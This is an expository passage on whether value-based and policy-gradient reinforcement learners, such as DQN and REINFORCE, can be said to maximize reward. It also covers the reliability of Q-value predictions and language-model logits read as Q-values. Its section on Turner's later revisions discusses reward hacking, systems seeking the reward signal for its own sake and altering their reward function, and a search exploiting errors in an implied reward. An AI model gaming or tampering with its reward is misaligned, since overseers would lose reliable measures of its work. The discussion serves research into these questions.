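Under this condition, ordinary temporal-difference methods, including Q-learning, converge to the correct values when those values are stored in a table. Suppose the prize in B has a basic value of 2 but the signal is 0 or 4 with equal probability. With suitably shrinking learning rates, the entry for "take" still settles at 2. If the signal is systematically wrong, convergence to the correct values is no longer guaranteed. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent for which healthy eating has basic value but whose signal responds to sugar.

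The theory fits DQN only as a special case. Writing on LessWrong as paul dfr, de Font-Reaulx described standard temporal-difference learning as the case in which the reward signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows it. DQN has no way to judge that a reward is misleading. In the parcel example, an agent that cared about deliveries and had reason to distrust the signal could disregard the reward of 2 it got for pressing. DQN would treat that reward as correct and raise the Q-value of "press" to match. When a critic asked which algorithms treat reward as evidence, de Font-Reaulx knew of no prominent one that fit the description well, but thought some Bayesian methods could be adapted to do so.

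A more modest version of the view fits DQN better. In *Two Notions of a Goal*, de Font-Reaulx distinguishes the states an agent pursues from reward, the measure of success by which it learns to pursue them. De Font-Reaulx agrees with Turner that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such, but argues that reward does more than shape their habits. One reason is that an agent that never stops learning has to weigh the rewards it knows about against the chance of finding better ones. Another is that animals appear to compare very different options on a single scale of value.

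The first reason is weak for DQN, which explores by choosing random actions at a fixed or scheduled rate and never estimates what it might learn from them. The second describes DQN well. Its Q-values put every option on one scale, in units of reward, and the agent takes the option with the highest value. But once its weights are frozen, the agent chooses only by its last estimates, so it keeps going to B after the prize has gone.

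### Turner's later revisions

Turner's later essay *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* distinguishes reward optimization, in which a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, from finding unintended ways to score well on a task. Turner thinks nearly all reported reward hacking is the second kind. Turner stands by the main claims of 2022 but now considers reward optimization more likely, and withdraws the argument that reward seeking would have to take hold early in training, when the system doesn't yet know what reward is. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. They may also learn the stereotype that smart AI systems always seek reward, and come to act it out.

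These revisions don't affect a DQN agent trained on Atari from random weights, with no text in its training data. From the start of training, its outputs are estimates of return, however poor, but producing them doesn't require knowledge of where rewards come from or how to interfere with them.

Turner still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer unless someone deliberately trains or instructs the system to be one. To disprove this, a system would have to choose more reward over doing the task in over 70% of cases where it can't have both, across a variety of tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by altering the reward function. The 2022 definition didn't require this. A DQN agent that reliably chose "press" over "deliver" could meet that definition, but it wouldn't count against the new prediction if pressing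 were only an unintended way to earn a reward of 2.

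## The case that the two kinds of agent hardly differ

Value-based and policy-gradient agents may do much the same thing and differ only in which parts of it they store. If so, it would make little sense to call only one a reward maximizer.

Fox and Loewenstein came to this view through a dispute in neuroscience. Researchers disagree about whether the brain stores values for actions, and some critics of that idea have proposed modelling animals with policy-gradient algorithms, which seem to do without them. Fox and Loewenstein reply that a policy-gradient agent doesn't need values to act but does need them to learn. Their evidence is the policy gradient theorem:

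$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\right]$$

Here Q^π(s, a) is the Q-value of the action under the current policy. REINFORCE replaces this Q-value with the observed return. In the earlier example, the agent went to B, took the 2, and made "go" more likely in proportion to a return of 1.8. That return is a rough estimate, from a single episode, of the Q-value of "go". The true value was about 1.38, because the agent still turned back half the time in B. The agent uses the estimate for one update and then discards it.

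A value-based agent, by contrast, keeps its Q-values and works out a policy from them each time it has to act. Both kinds of agent alternate between evaluating their current policy and improving it, which Sutton and Barto call generalized policy iteration in their textbook. Fox and Loewenstein conclude that values come from the objective, since expected discounted reward is a value, and that switching algorithms can't get rid of them. They acknowledge that some policy-gradient variants never represent value directly and instead keep a running trace of the states and actions they have visited.

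This argument treats the agent as the whole algorithm, including the part that learns. That suits an animal, which keeps learning all its life, better than it suits a frozen network. Once training stops, REINFORCE no longer estimates any returns, while DQN still computes a Q-value for every action before choosing one. So the argument shows only that the two kinds of agent learn in similar ways, and it would take some mathematics to show that their trained networks contain similar information.

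### Deriving a policy from Q-values

Many policy-gradient algorithms add a bonus for randomness, so that the policy doesn't settle on one action too early. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, which is zero when the agent always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. With the bonus, the best policy in a state is the one that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[\, Q(s,a) - \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) \,\right]$$

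The temperature τ sets how much randomness is worth compared with reward. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total, which requires Q(s, a) − τ log π(a | s) to be the same for every action. Call that shared number V(s). Rearranging gives

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}\right), \qquad V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\tau}\right)$$

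where the second equation makes the probabilities add up to 1. The scores that a policy network turns into probabilities are called logits, and the network does this by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The logits of the best policy are therefore its Q-values divided by τ, plus a constant that can differ from state to state.

With the Q-values in state A fixed at 1.8 for "go" and 1 for "take", a temperature τ of 0.5 makes V about 1.89 and the probability of "go" about 0.83. At a temperature of 0.1, that probability is above 0.999. As τ approaches zero, V approaches the largest Q-value and the policy becomes greedy, so DQN's action selection is the limiting case of this formula.

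The number h_A, which controlled the REINFORCE agent's choice in A, is the difference between two logits. Training with the entropy bonus would bring it to (1.8 − 1)/0.5 = 1.6. Anyone who knew the temperature could then multiply h_A by it to find that "go" is worth 0.8 more than "take". The first section said that Q-values are predictions and h_A is not, but this overstates the difference once an agent has finished training with the entropy bonus.

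However, if the bonus also counts at later steps, the Q-values change. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) defines Q-values this way, including all future entropy bonuses in the value of the next state. Solving its equations for the two-state task at a temperature of 0.5 gives about 2.08 for "go" in A, although no route from A earns more than 1.8 in discounted reward. In B, "take" is worth 2 and "back" about 1.92, so the agent takes the prize only 54% of the time, because moving between the two states keeps earning it the bonus. These "soft" Q-values predict the sum of reward and entropy bonuses, and an agent that maximizes that sum may be quite poor at maximizing reward alone. At temperatures such as 0.01, the difference is usually small.

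Nachum and colleagues also proved a relation that holds for every action in every state, whether or not the agent would choose it. For an environment without randomness it is

$$V(s) - \gamma V(s') = r(s,a) - \tau \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

If a policy and a set of state values satisfy this equation everywhere, both are optimal. Path Consistency Learning trains a network to reduce the mismatch between the two sides. In one version, the agent computes both the policy and the state values from a single set of Q-values, so it has no separate critic. With one-step updates, this version is a form of soft Q-learning. Removing the replay buffer and taking the temperature to zero turns the version with a separate critic into a slight variant of A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm.

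### Do they learn in the same way?

In *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) showed that the two methods can match in their updates as well as in the policy they learn. They write each Q-value as V plus τ times the log-probability of the action, and substitute this into the squared error that Q-learning reduces. The gradient of that error then splits into τ times a policy gradient and the gradient of an error in V.

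Suppose both Q-values in A start at 0, so the agent picks each action half the time, and suppose "go" always returns 1.8 and "take" always returns 1. With a learning rate of 1, the average Q-learning update raises "go" by 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 and "take" by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This equals a rise of 0.7 for both actions, plus a rise of 0.2 for "go" and a drop of 0.2 for "take". The shared rise corrects the agent's estimate of how good it is to be in A and doesn't change its choices. The remaining changes equal the policy-gradient update, 0.4 up for "go" and 0.4 down for "take", multiplied by the temperature of 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial on the same framework, also explains the shared part by noting that a policy gradient can't determine a constant that applies to every action in a state.

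The result holds only if the agent chooses its actions from the probabilities its own Q-values imply. DQN doesn't, because it acts mostly greedily and learns from a replay buffer. The two gradients are equal only on average, so individual updates can differ. The match also requires a weight of 1/τ on the error in V. At a temperature τ of 0.01, that weight is 100, whereas A2C normally uses 0.5.

Schulman and colleagues tested the equivalence on Atari games by changing only the update rule in A2C, which they replaced with a Q-learning rule. A weight of 100 made learning unstable under both rules, so they rescaled the Q-learning gradients to match A2C's usual settings. The learning curves were then almost identical in most games, and the Q-learning version didn't need a target network or a schedule of random moves. This is good evidence that the two update rules behave alike in practice, but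 weaker evidence about DQN, because the Q-learning agent used A2C's network, exploration and data collection.

Schulman and colleagues wanted to explain why Q-learning often works well even though the Q-values it estimates are "very inaccurate". They suggest as a partial explanation that Q-learning is carrying out policy-gradient updates. If that is right, a DQN agent can play well without predicting return accurately, so its success doesn't show that its outputs are accurate predictions. The equivalence is therefore as much evidence against the reward-maximizing view of DQN as it is for a reward-maximizing view of policy gradients.

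### What the equivalence leaves out

The most obvious omission is the constant for each state. It doesn't affect the policy's choices, but it does affect learning, because Q-learning uses the value of B to calculate the value of "go" in A.

That is also why the two families can learn different things from the same episode. In the earlier examples, the first trip to B earned a reward of 2, which made "go" more likely under REINFORCE but left its Q-value at 0 under Q-learning. Schulman and colleagues compared methods that both build their targets from several steps of observed reward followed by an estimate, so those methods are more alike than plain REINFORCE and ordinary DQN.

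The equivalence also depends on the entropy bonus. Without it, REINFORCE keeps increasing h_A as long as "go" does better than "take". The probability of "go" approaches 1 and h_A grows without limit, while the difference between the true Q-values stays at 0.8. The logits would still favor the better action, but their size would mostly reflect how long training lasted.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, found a contrast of this kind when they trained the logits of the same small transformer with both methods. The task was to find a path between two points in a network of 100 points, where only some pairs were connected. The policy-gradient model, which had no penalty for moving away from its starting policy, reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs. But its answers became less varied until it gave only one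 path for each pair, even when many were correct. The researchers proved that variety keeps falling after accuracy reaches 100%.

Their Q-learning model kept producing varied outputs. They gave it a reward of 1 for reaching the target and subtracted 1 for every step between unconnected points. In theory, the logit for any allowed step that leads towards the target then settles at 1, the reward that will follow, and the logit for an illegal jump to a useful point settles at 0. These logits are predictions of return in the ordinary sense, unlike the policy-gradient model's. The Q-learning model also did considerably better than the policy-gradient model on pairs that were not in the training data.

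But when the only reward was for a completely valid path, Q-learning's accuracy fell to almost zero, while policy gradient learned well with the same reward and network. The Q-learning update for an early step copies the best value available at the next point, whether or not the step was allowed. The model chose its next step almost entirely from the target and its current position, so it couldn't keep track of an earlier illegal step, and the logits for all steps short of the target drifted to the same number. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two kinds of agent hardly differ.

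### Language models as Q-functions

A language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it turns logits into probabilities with the same exponential formula. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treated the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the logits of any language model are the optimal soft Q-values for some reward function. The proof relies on adding a token to a text having only one possible result.

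The theorem shows only that a model's logits are optimal soft Q-values for some reward function. Such a function can be worked out backwards from any set of logits, including those of a bad model. Suppose a policy in A picks "take" 83% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. Its logits are optimal soft Q-values if "take" is worth 2.6 and "go" is worth 1.8. In the actual task, "take" is worth 1 and the policy is a mistake. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a model predicts the reward it was trained on, or any reward its designers had in mind.

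Training can bring the implied reward closer to a chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. In one example, they put a false salary and job title into a summary of a post about a job offer. The reward implied by the trained model's probabilities picked out the false words, even though DPO only uses judgments of whole responses. In another test, the model considered several candidate continuations at once and kept the most probable. With five candidates, its summaries won 10 to 15% more comparisons against human-preferred ones. With more than five, the summaries grew much longer and won less often, which the researchers took as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the implied reward. DPO adjusts the reward for which the policy is already optimal, and the researchers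 noted that it "does not train a policy to maximize reward".

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models trained only to predict text. Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward function from an expert's behavior, and Li and colleagues showed that next-token training solves a standard problem in that field if we treat the writers of the training text as the experts. In their experiments, the resulting reward could beat reward models trained on human preferences. But for a complete response, this reward is the log-probability of the response plus a constant that depends on the prompt, so saying that the model maximizes it adds little to saying that the model favors likely text. Li and colleagues also point out that many reward functions fit the same expert behavior, so even perfect knowledge of the expert wouldn't reveal the true one.

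Several later papers build on this reading. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) uses it to train models on reasoning tasks, *Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025) refers to logits as an implicit Q-function throughout, and *LC-ERD* (2026) gives another proof that the two are identical. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the soft Q-value formula to motivate, but not prove, the hypothesis that language models contain neurons that predict whether an answer will be correct.

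Attempts to use logits as Q-values have had trouble with the arbitrary constant in each state's logits. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where every reward is zero and the only aim is to stay close to the original model. The original model is then already optimal, so a policy gradient doesn't change it. A Q-learning update on its logits still changes them, because next-token training never made the constants in successive states consistent with each other. ShiQ avoids this by learning how far the Q-values should move from the original logits. This correction would be unnecessary if the original logits were already good Q-values for the task.

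*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards calculated from a model's probabilities with rewards from a separate output added to the same model. The first kind relied more on the particular words in a response and was less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. It did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. In another experiment, a model had to recognize routes that visit every point in a network exactly once. The reward calculated from its probabilities distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, but the model itself produced no correct routes. This reward compares a response's probability with its probability under the original model, so a correct route can score higher than an incorrect one and still be far too unlikely to appear. A model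 can therefore evaluate responses very accurately but behave poorly, even when the same probabilities supply both the evaluation and the policy.

### Where each family is used

Policy gradient methods dominate reinforcement learning for language models. Clavier and colleagues describe REINFORCE, its variants and PPO as the standard approaches and write that Q-learning has received far less attention. Wang and colleagues call Q-learning well known in game playing but rare in language models. One reason is that a language model is already a reasonable policy before reinforcement learning starts, so improving it directly is natural. *Q-SFT* (2024) notes that learning values differs so much from predicting tokens that it usually requires adding new outputs with untrained weights.

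Value learning can still provide training signals. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that trains a separate model to output a Q-value for each token. The survey presents this as a fix for rewards calculated from a policy's own probabilities, which mix up how good a token is with how likely the policy was to write it.

Q-learning is attractive in practice mainly because it can reuse old data. A basic policy gradient needs new responses from the current model for every update, and generating them with a large model takes a lot of compute. Q-learning has traditionally been used for tasks with few actions. *Learning in Complex Action Spaces Without Policy Gradients* (Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević, 2024) reports that researchers often prefer value-based methods on Atari, and policy gradients when there are too many actions to compare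 one by one, as when a robot can apply any amount of force at each joint.

Tavakoli and colleagues argue that this division isn't inherent in the two families. Their Q-learning agent evaluates only a sample of actions, and trains a second network to suggest actions likely to have high Q-values. It performed strongly on a set of simulated control tasks, even against leading policy-based methods. The second network is very close to being a policy, so this agent, like a PPO agent with a critic, stores both of the parts that Fox and Loewenstein distinguish. But the Q-learning agent still uses its Q-values when it acts, whereas PPO uses its critic only for training.

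## What a Q-value refers to when it is trained on other Q-values

A DQN agent acts on its Q-values, so it matters whether they predict return. Q-values in a converged table do. Whether a network's Q-values do depends largely on their training targets, which are usually computed from other Q-values.

### What the agent observes and what it estimates

In the bootstrapped target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the agent observes only the reward r and the next state s′. The maximum comes from the network, which assigns a value to every action in s′, including actions the agent has never tried there.

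When r is 0, the target contains no reward. In Pong, nobody scores until someone misses the ball, so nearly every target is 0.99 times the network's own estimate for the next screen (DQN's discount factor on Atari was 0.99). Suppose a single reward of 1 arrives with the hundredth decision of an episode. Of the first 100 targets, only the last contains that reward, and each of the others is 0.99 times the largest Q-value one step later. If all the Q-values are right, the first decision has a value of about 0.37, but an error at any step passes back to all the earlier ones.

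Oddly, the Q-network is supposed to predict returns but learns mostly from its own estimates, whereas the agent in REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, learns from measured returns and makes no predictions.

### Why the gradient ignores the target's weights

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) point out in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* that DQN's training targets depend on the network's weights, whereas the targets in ordinary supervised learning are fixed before training starts. Their algorithm nevertheless treats the target as a constant at each gradient step and changes only the prediction.

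The two-state task shows why. Suppose the table already has the correct value of 2 for "take" in B but still has 0 for "go" in A. The target for "go" is 1.8, so the error is also 1.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, Q-learning raises "go" to 0.9 and leaves B unchanged. An update that followed the full gradient would also lower "take" in B by 0.81, to 1.19, because lowering the target reduces the error just as raising the prediction does. This would make a value based on an observed reward less accurate to bring it closer to an initial guess.

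The full-gradient method is known as the residual gradient algorithm. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (Wang and Ueda, 2021) showed that its learning time grows with the square of the task's length, while Q-learning's grows linearly. When γ is close to 1, the residual gradient algorithm also leaves the sum of the two neighboring Q-values almost unchanged, so an agent whose values all start too low takes a long time to raise them.

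*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) notes that updates that ignore half of the gradient aren't the gradient of any objective. The usual assurance that small enough steps will reduce some fixed measure of error therefore doesn't apply.

With a target network, the target really is constant for a while. Without one, an update that raises the Q-value of one frame often raises the Q-values of the next frame too, because successive frames look alike, so the target moves away as the prediction approaches it. Taking targets from an older copy of the network delays this effect, and training is ordinary regression until the algorithm makes a new copy. But the copy adds no information about reward, since its outputs are what the same network would have predicted earlier.

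### Three things a Q-value could mean

A Q-value could refer to the return of the agent's current greedy policy, to the optimal return, or to the network's own estimate one step later. These are all the same number in a finished table, but they can differ during training. They differed after update 3 in the first section's example, when the entries in A were 0.5 for "take" and 0 for "go", and those in B were 1 for "take" and 0 for "back".

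| Possible meaning of the entry for "back" in B | Value |
|---|---|
| Return from going back and then acting greedily | 0.9 |
| Return from going back and then acting optimally | 1.62 |
| The agent's discounted estimate for A | 0.45 |

The greedy agent would take the 1 in A, which gives the first number. An optimal agent would return to B for the 2. The next update for "back" would use neither of these and would move its entry from 0 toward 0.45.

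Mnih and colleagues use two of these meanings. They define the function they want to approximate as the highest return that any policy could achieve, but they also write that the algorithm learns about the greedy policy. If a Q-value means what its designers intended, the optimal return is the natural choice, and tabular Q-learning converges to it. But no update compares a Q-value with the optimal return or measures the greedy policy's return, and the greedy policy can change whenever the weights do.

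A Q-value is a prediction of reward if a chain of updates connects it to rewards the agent has observed, even though each update uses the agent's own later estimate. If Q-values referred only to those estimates, they would be about nothing except other Q-values. Similarly, a weather forecaster might correct Monday's forecast for Friday using Tuesday's forecast for Friday. Monday's forecast is still about Friday's weather, as long as someone eventually checks the weather on Friday and the correction is passed back to the earlier forecasts. Links in the chain of updates can be weak or missing, so some of a network's Q-values may be much better predictions than others.

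Some evidence suggests that the links hold in trained DQN agents. In a Pong example from Mnih and colleagues, every action has a value of about 0.7 while the ball is far away. As the ball approaches, the value of "down" falls to −0.9, because moving down would now miss the ball and lose a point. In Breakout, the value of the state rises from about 17 to 21 when the agent is about to break through the wall of bricks, and passes 23 once the ball is through. These are two examples the researchers selected, so they don't show how accurate the values are in general, but they would be hard to explain without saying that the network predicts reward.

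### DQN's values were not predictions of the score

On Atari, DQN predicted rewards clipped to 1, 0 or −1, not the game's points. On Space Invaders, the average score reached about 2,000 while the average Q-value stayed at around 10 or below.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) argues that clipping rewards makes the agent optimize how often it gets them instead of their sum. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts the same as eating a pellet. The agent trained on clipped rewards did not favor ghosts over pellets. The researchers then trained an agent on the unclipped rewards using Pop-Art, which rescales the targets so that one learning rate works for every game. That agent pursued ghosts and scored higher. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also describes clipping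 as a radical change to the agent's objective, though one that can help when the frequency of rewards is a good proxy for their total.

Learning from the real rewards didn't always help. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of 57 games. In Time Pilot, it quickly shot a mothership, which earned many points and advanced the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved, and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor. A DQN agent makes about 15 decisions a second, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 10 seconds away counts for 22% of its size and a reward 30 seconds away for about 1%.

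In games with several lives, Mnih and colleagues also treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode during training. The Q-values in those games therefore predicted clipped, discounted reward only up to the next lost life.

"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" also limited each error to between −1 and 1 in its updates. Suppose an action leads to a return of 10 one time in ten and to nothing otherwise, so its expected return is 1. Without the limit, the updates balance when the Q-value is 1. With it, the rare large error counts as only 1, and the updates balance when 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 × Q, which gives a Q-value of about 0.11. The agent would then prefer an action that always leads to a return of 0.5, even though that is half the expected return. The limit has little effect when similar situations lead to similar returns, but when they don't, even a perfectly trained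 Q-value isn't an expected return.

Later Atari agents mostly gave up reward clipping. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the dominant method became learning a compressed version of each Q-value from the unclipped rewards. Agent57, then the state-of-the-art Atari agent, used this method. Its outputs are not in points either, but they do reflect the difference in reward between eating a ghost and eating a pellet.

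### How values can grow without limit

*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives an example of how learning from one's own estimates can fail, as a warning about combining compact representations of value with dynamic programming. The task has two states, and the first leads to the second. Every reward is 0, so the true value of each state is 0. A single weight w determines both estimates, which are w for the first state and 2w for the second.

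Suppose the algorithm updates only the first state. The target is γ × 2w and the prediction is w, so with a step size α the change in w is

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(2\gamma w - w) = \alpha\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, w grows by 8% at each update. If it starts at 1, it reaches 2.2 after 10 updates, 47 after 50 and about 2,200 after 100.

Before the first update, the prediction is 1 and the target is 1.8, a gap of 0.8. The update raises the prediction to 1.08, but the same weight also determines the second state's value, so the target rises to 1.944 and the gap widens to 0.864. In a table, the second state's value would not have changed, so the gap would have narrowed. If γ were below 0.5, the weight would shrink toward its correct value of 0.

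A target network doesn't fix this. If the algorithm copies w into the target every 50 updates, the prediction gets very close to 1.8 before the next copy, then moves toward 3.24. The weight passes 2,000 after about 630 updates instead of 99.

Updating the second state would help. If that state leads back to itself, its target is 1.8w and its prediction is 2w, so each update there lowers w by 4%. This makes w shrink overall if the second state gets at least two updates for each update to the first. An agent that learned from states as often as it visited them would update the second state many times for each visit to the first. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning* that learning the value of a fixed policy converges if the estimates are weighted sums of features and states are sampled as often as the policy visits them in the long run. The estimates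 can diverge if the sampling ignores those frequencies.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) uses the standard name "deadly triad" for the combination that causes the trouble: estimates that share weights, targets built from estimates, and off-policy data. DQN has all three. PPO's critic usually has only the first two, because it learns from data that the current policy has just collected.

### How often this happens in deep networks

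*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. Rewards were clipped to between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in absolute value. A run counted as "soft divergence" if any Q-value exceeded that bound.

Soft divergence was common, though no run produced values that grew without limit. It occurred in 61% of runs that used plain Q-learning without a target network. It also occurred in 94% of runs whose targets contained only one observed reward, but in only 21% of those whose targets contained ten. Values often passed a million and then came back down to a plausible size. Adding a second adjustable weight to the example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy had a similar effect, as the estimates first seemed to diverge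 and then converged to 0.

The 61% doesn't apply to DQN as people normally use it. Versions with a target network were the most stable, and in one that also corrects for the upward bias of the maximum, Q-values exceeded 100 in only about 10% of runs. But the values an agent can realistically reach are usually far below 100, so a run that never crossed that limit could still have had very inaccurate Q-values.

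In runs with impossible values, the agent tended to play badly, though some agents with values of around 1,000 played reasonably well because the values still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. Larger networks played better, but under plain Q-learning they diverged in 67% of runs, compared with 53% for small networks. The researchers had expected larger networks to diverge less often, because a more flexible network should behave more like a table.

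Wang and Ueda later observed DQN itself diverging in realistic settings. They also gave a condition for exponential growth, which is roughly that an update raises the discounted target by more than it raises the prediction. In the example with w and 2w, an update raises the target 1.8 times as much as the prediction. Two successive video frames affect the weights in nearly the same way, so when γ is close to 1, updates come close to meeting this condition. Wang and Ueda changed DQN's loss so that it can't increase when the target network is updated, and the new version learned several difficult Atari games that DQN couldn't.

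Gallici and colleagues proved that learning converges if the network rescales the signals between its layers (LayerNorm) and training penalizes large weights. This holds even with off-policy data and without a target network or replay buffer. Their simplified Q-learning algorithm also converged on a classic task where unregularized versions diverge. It trained up to 50 times faster than traditional DQN and performed competitively with much more complicated agents on Atari.

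*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) argues that the bias from taking a maximum can't fully explain the instability, and points to feedback between the targets, the noisy fitting of values and the network's changing internal features. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) derived an exact formula for how the values of an infinitely wide network change while its targets are frozen. Their method learned stably as new data came in, in a small grid world without randomness. They also cite a 2024 proof by Che and colleagues that, on a fixed dataset, learning with periodic target updates converges for linear networks with more weights than they need, so a target network can work with many weights even though it fails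 with a single weight.

### Consistent values can still be wrong

Convergence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Training can only check whether a Q-value agrees with its target, and the average gap between the two is the Bellman error. The value error is the gap between a Q-value and the true return, which the agent normally can't measure. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied how the two are related when the policy is fixed, so that no maximum is involved. If Δ is the value error, the Bellman error ε is

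$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right]$$

Errors in the same direction therefore cancel. With γ = 0.99, a network whose values are all 100 too high has a Bellman error of 1 everywhere. A network whose values are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low has the same Bellman error on average, although it is 100 times as accurate. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that an average Bellman error of 1 allows an average value error of anything from about 0.5 to 100.

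This weakens the guarantee from the second section, that acting greedily on Q-values within δ of the optimal ones loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) of return. Using the guarantee requires knowing δ, which can't be determined from DQN's training loss.

Missing data makes the problem worse. Suppose a replay buffer for the two-state task contains only "go" in A and "back" in B. If the network gives the untried action "take" in B a value of 10, then values of 9 for "go" and 8.1 for "back" fit the data perfectly, although the true values are 1.8 and 1.62. Any other large number in place of 10 would also work, so infinitely many wrong solutions have zero Bellman error on this buffer. An agent that kept collecting data would go to B, take the prize, receive 2 and start to correct its values, but an agent that learned only from the fixed buffer would never correct them.

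Fujimoto and colleagues found the same pattern in five simulated robot tasks. They compared the residual gradient method, which minimizes the Bellman error directly, with a method that fits the network to targets held fixed between periodic updates, as DQN does. On the humanoid robot task with the noisiest data, the residual gradient method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its values were off by 63% of the average true value. The fixed-target method had a Bellman error of 484, but its values were off by 10%.

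These results support DQN's method of training, but they also make its loss a poor check on its predictions. To check the predictions directly, one could run the greedy policy many times from the same state and compare the average discounted return with the Q-value. Fujimoto and colleagues measured the true values this way, by running the policy they were evaluating.

### Two meanings of the temporal-difference error

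The error for a single transition, r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), is called the temporal-difference error. Richard Sutton's 1988 paper on temporal differences described it first as the difference between successive predictions, and then as the difference between a target and a prediction. Researchers have used the two descriptions interchangeably ever since, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) shows that they can give different values in deep networks.

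In their terms, the explicit error is the target minus the prediction. The implicit error is how much the update changes the prediction for that state and action, divided by the learning rate. The two are always equal when Q-values are stored in a table. When the first section's agent raised the entry for "go" from 0 to 0.45, the change divided by the learning rate of 0.5 was 0.9, the same as the explicit error. If the prediction is a weighted sum of features, the implicit error equals the explicit error multiplied by the sum of the squared features. In the example with w and 2w, the second state has a feature of 2, so the implicit error there is four times the explicit error. Nonlinear layers also make the two errors differ, as does training on batches, because each transition in a batch changes the predictions for the others.

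Rojas and Lee trained DQN on Breakout with networks of 0.4 million and 6.7 million weights. The two errors differed more in the larger network, and the difference shrank as learning stabilized. The choice between them can affect algorithms that use the error to calculate something else, such as the average reward per step. For DQN, the main consequence is that the size of an error no longer shows how much the agent's prediction will change. The two errors can also agree when the predictions are inaccurate. In the first state of the divergence example, where the feature is 1, they agree at every update while w climbs past 2,000.

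### Targets that no policy could earn

A Q-value can also fail to describe any policy the agent could follow. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) calls this delusional bias. Each target assumes that the agent will take the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. But a network of fixed size can't represent every combination of choices, so different targets may assume actions that no single policy available to the network could combine.

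The example has four states in a row, with no discounting. "Forward" moves the agent to the next state and earns 2 when taken in the last one. "Stop" ends the episode, except in the first state, where it earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent to the fourth state instead. Going forward every time earns 2. But the Q-function has only two weights. It gives "forward" a value of 0.8 times the first weight in the second state and −1 times that weight in the third, and it gives "stop" a value of 0 in both. The agent goes forward in the second state only if the weight is positive, and in the third only if it is negative, so it can't do both.

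The best policy these weights allow is to stop in the first state and go forward in the fourth, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average. Q-learning doesn't find this policy. Suppose the first weight is −2, as the best policy's values require. "Forward" then has a value of 2 in the third state, so the target for "forward" in the second state is also 2, but its current value there is −1.6. The update raises the weight, which lowers the value of "forward" in the third and fourth states. When the agent chooses at random half the time, learning settles on values that make it stop in the fourth state as well, and it earns 0.3.

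The target of 2 was calculated as if the agent would go forward in both the second and third states. It was neither the return of the greedy policy nor that of the best policy the agent could have. The error didn't come from noise in the Q-values, so it is separate from the upward bias caused by taking a maximum, and longer training or more data would not remove it. Lu and colleagues point out that any network of fixed size has some combination of choices it cannot produce.

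It is uncertain how much this affects DQN. A network with millions of weights can represent far more combinations than one with two, and the evidence from Atari is indirect. Lu and colleagues showed that delusional bias can make an agent do better when trained with a different discount factor from the one used to score it. They found that adjusting the discount factor during training helped on some Atari games, but that improvement could have other causes.

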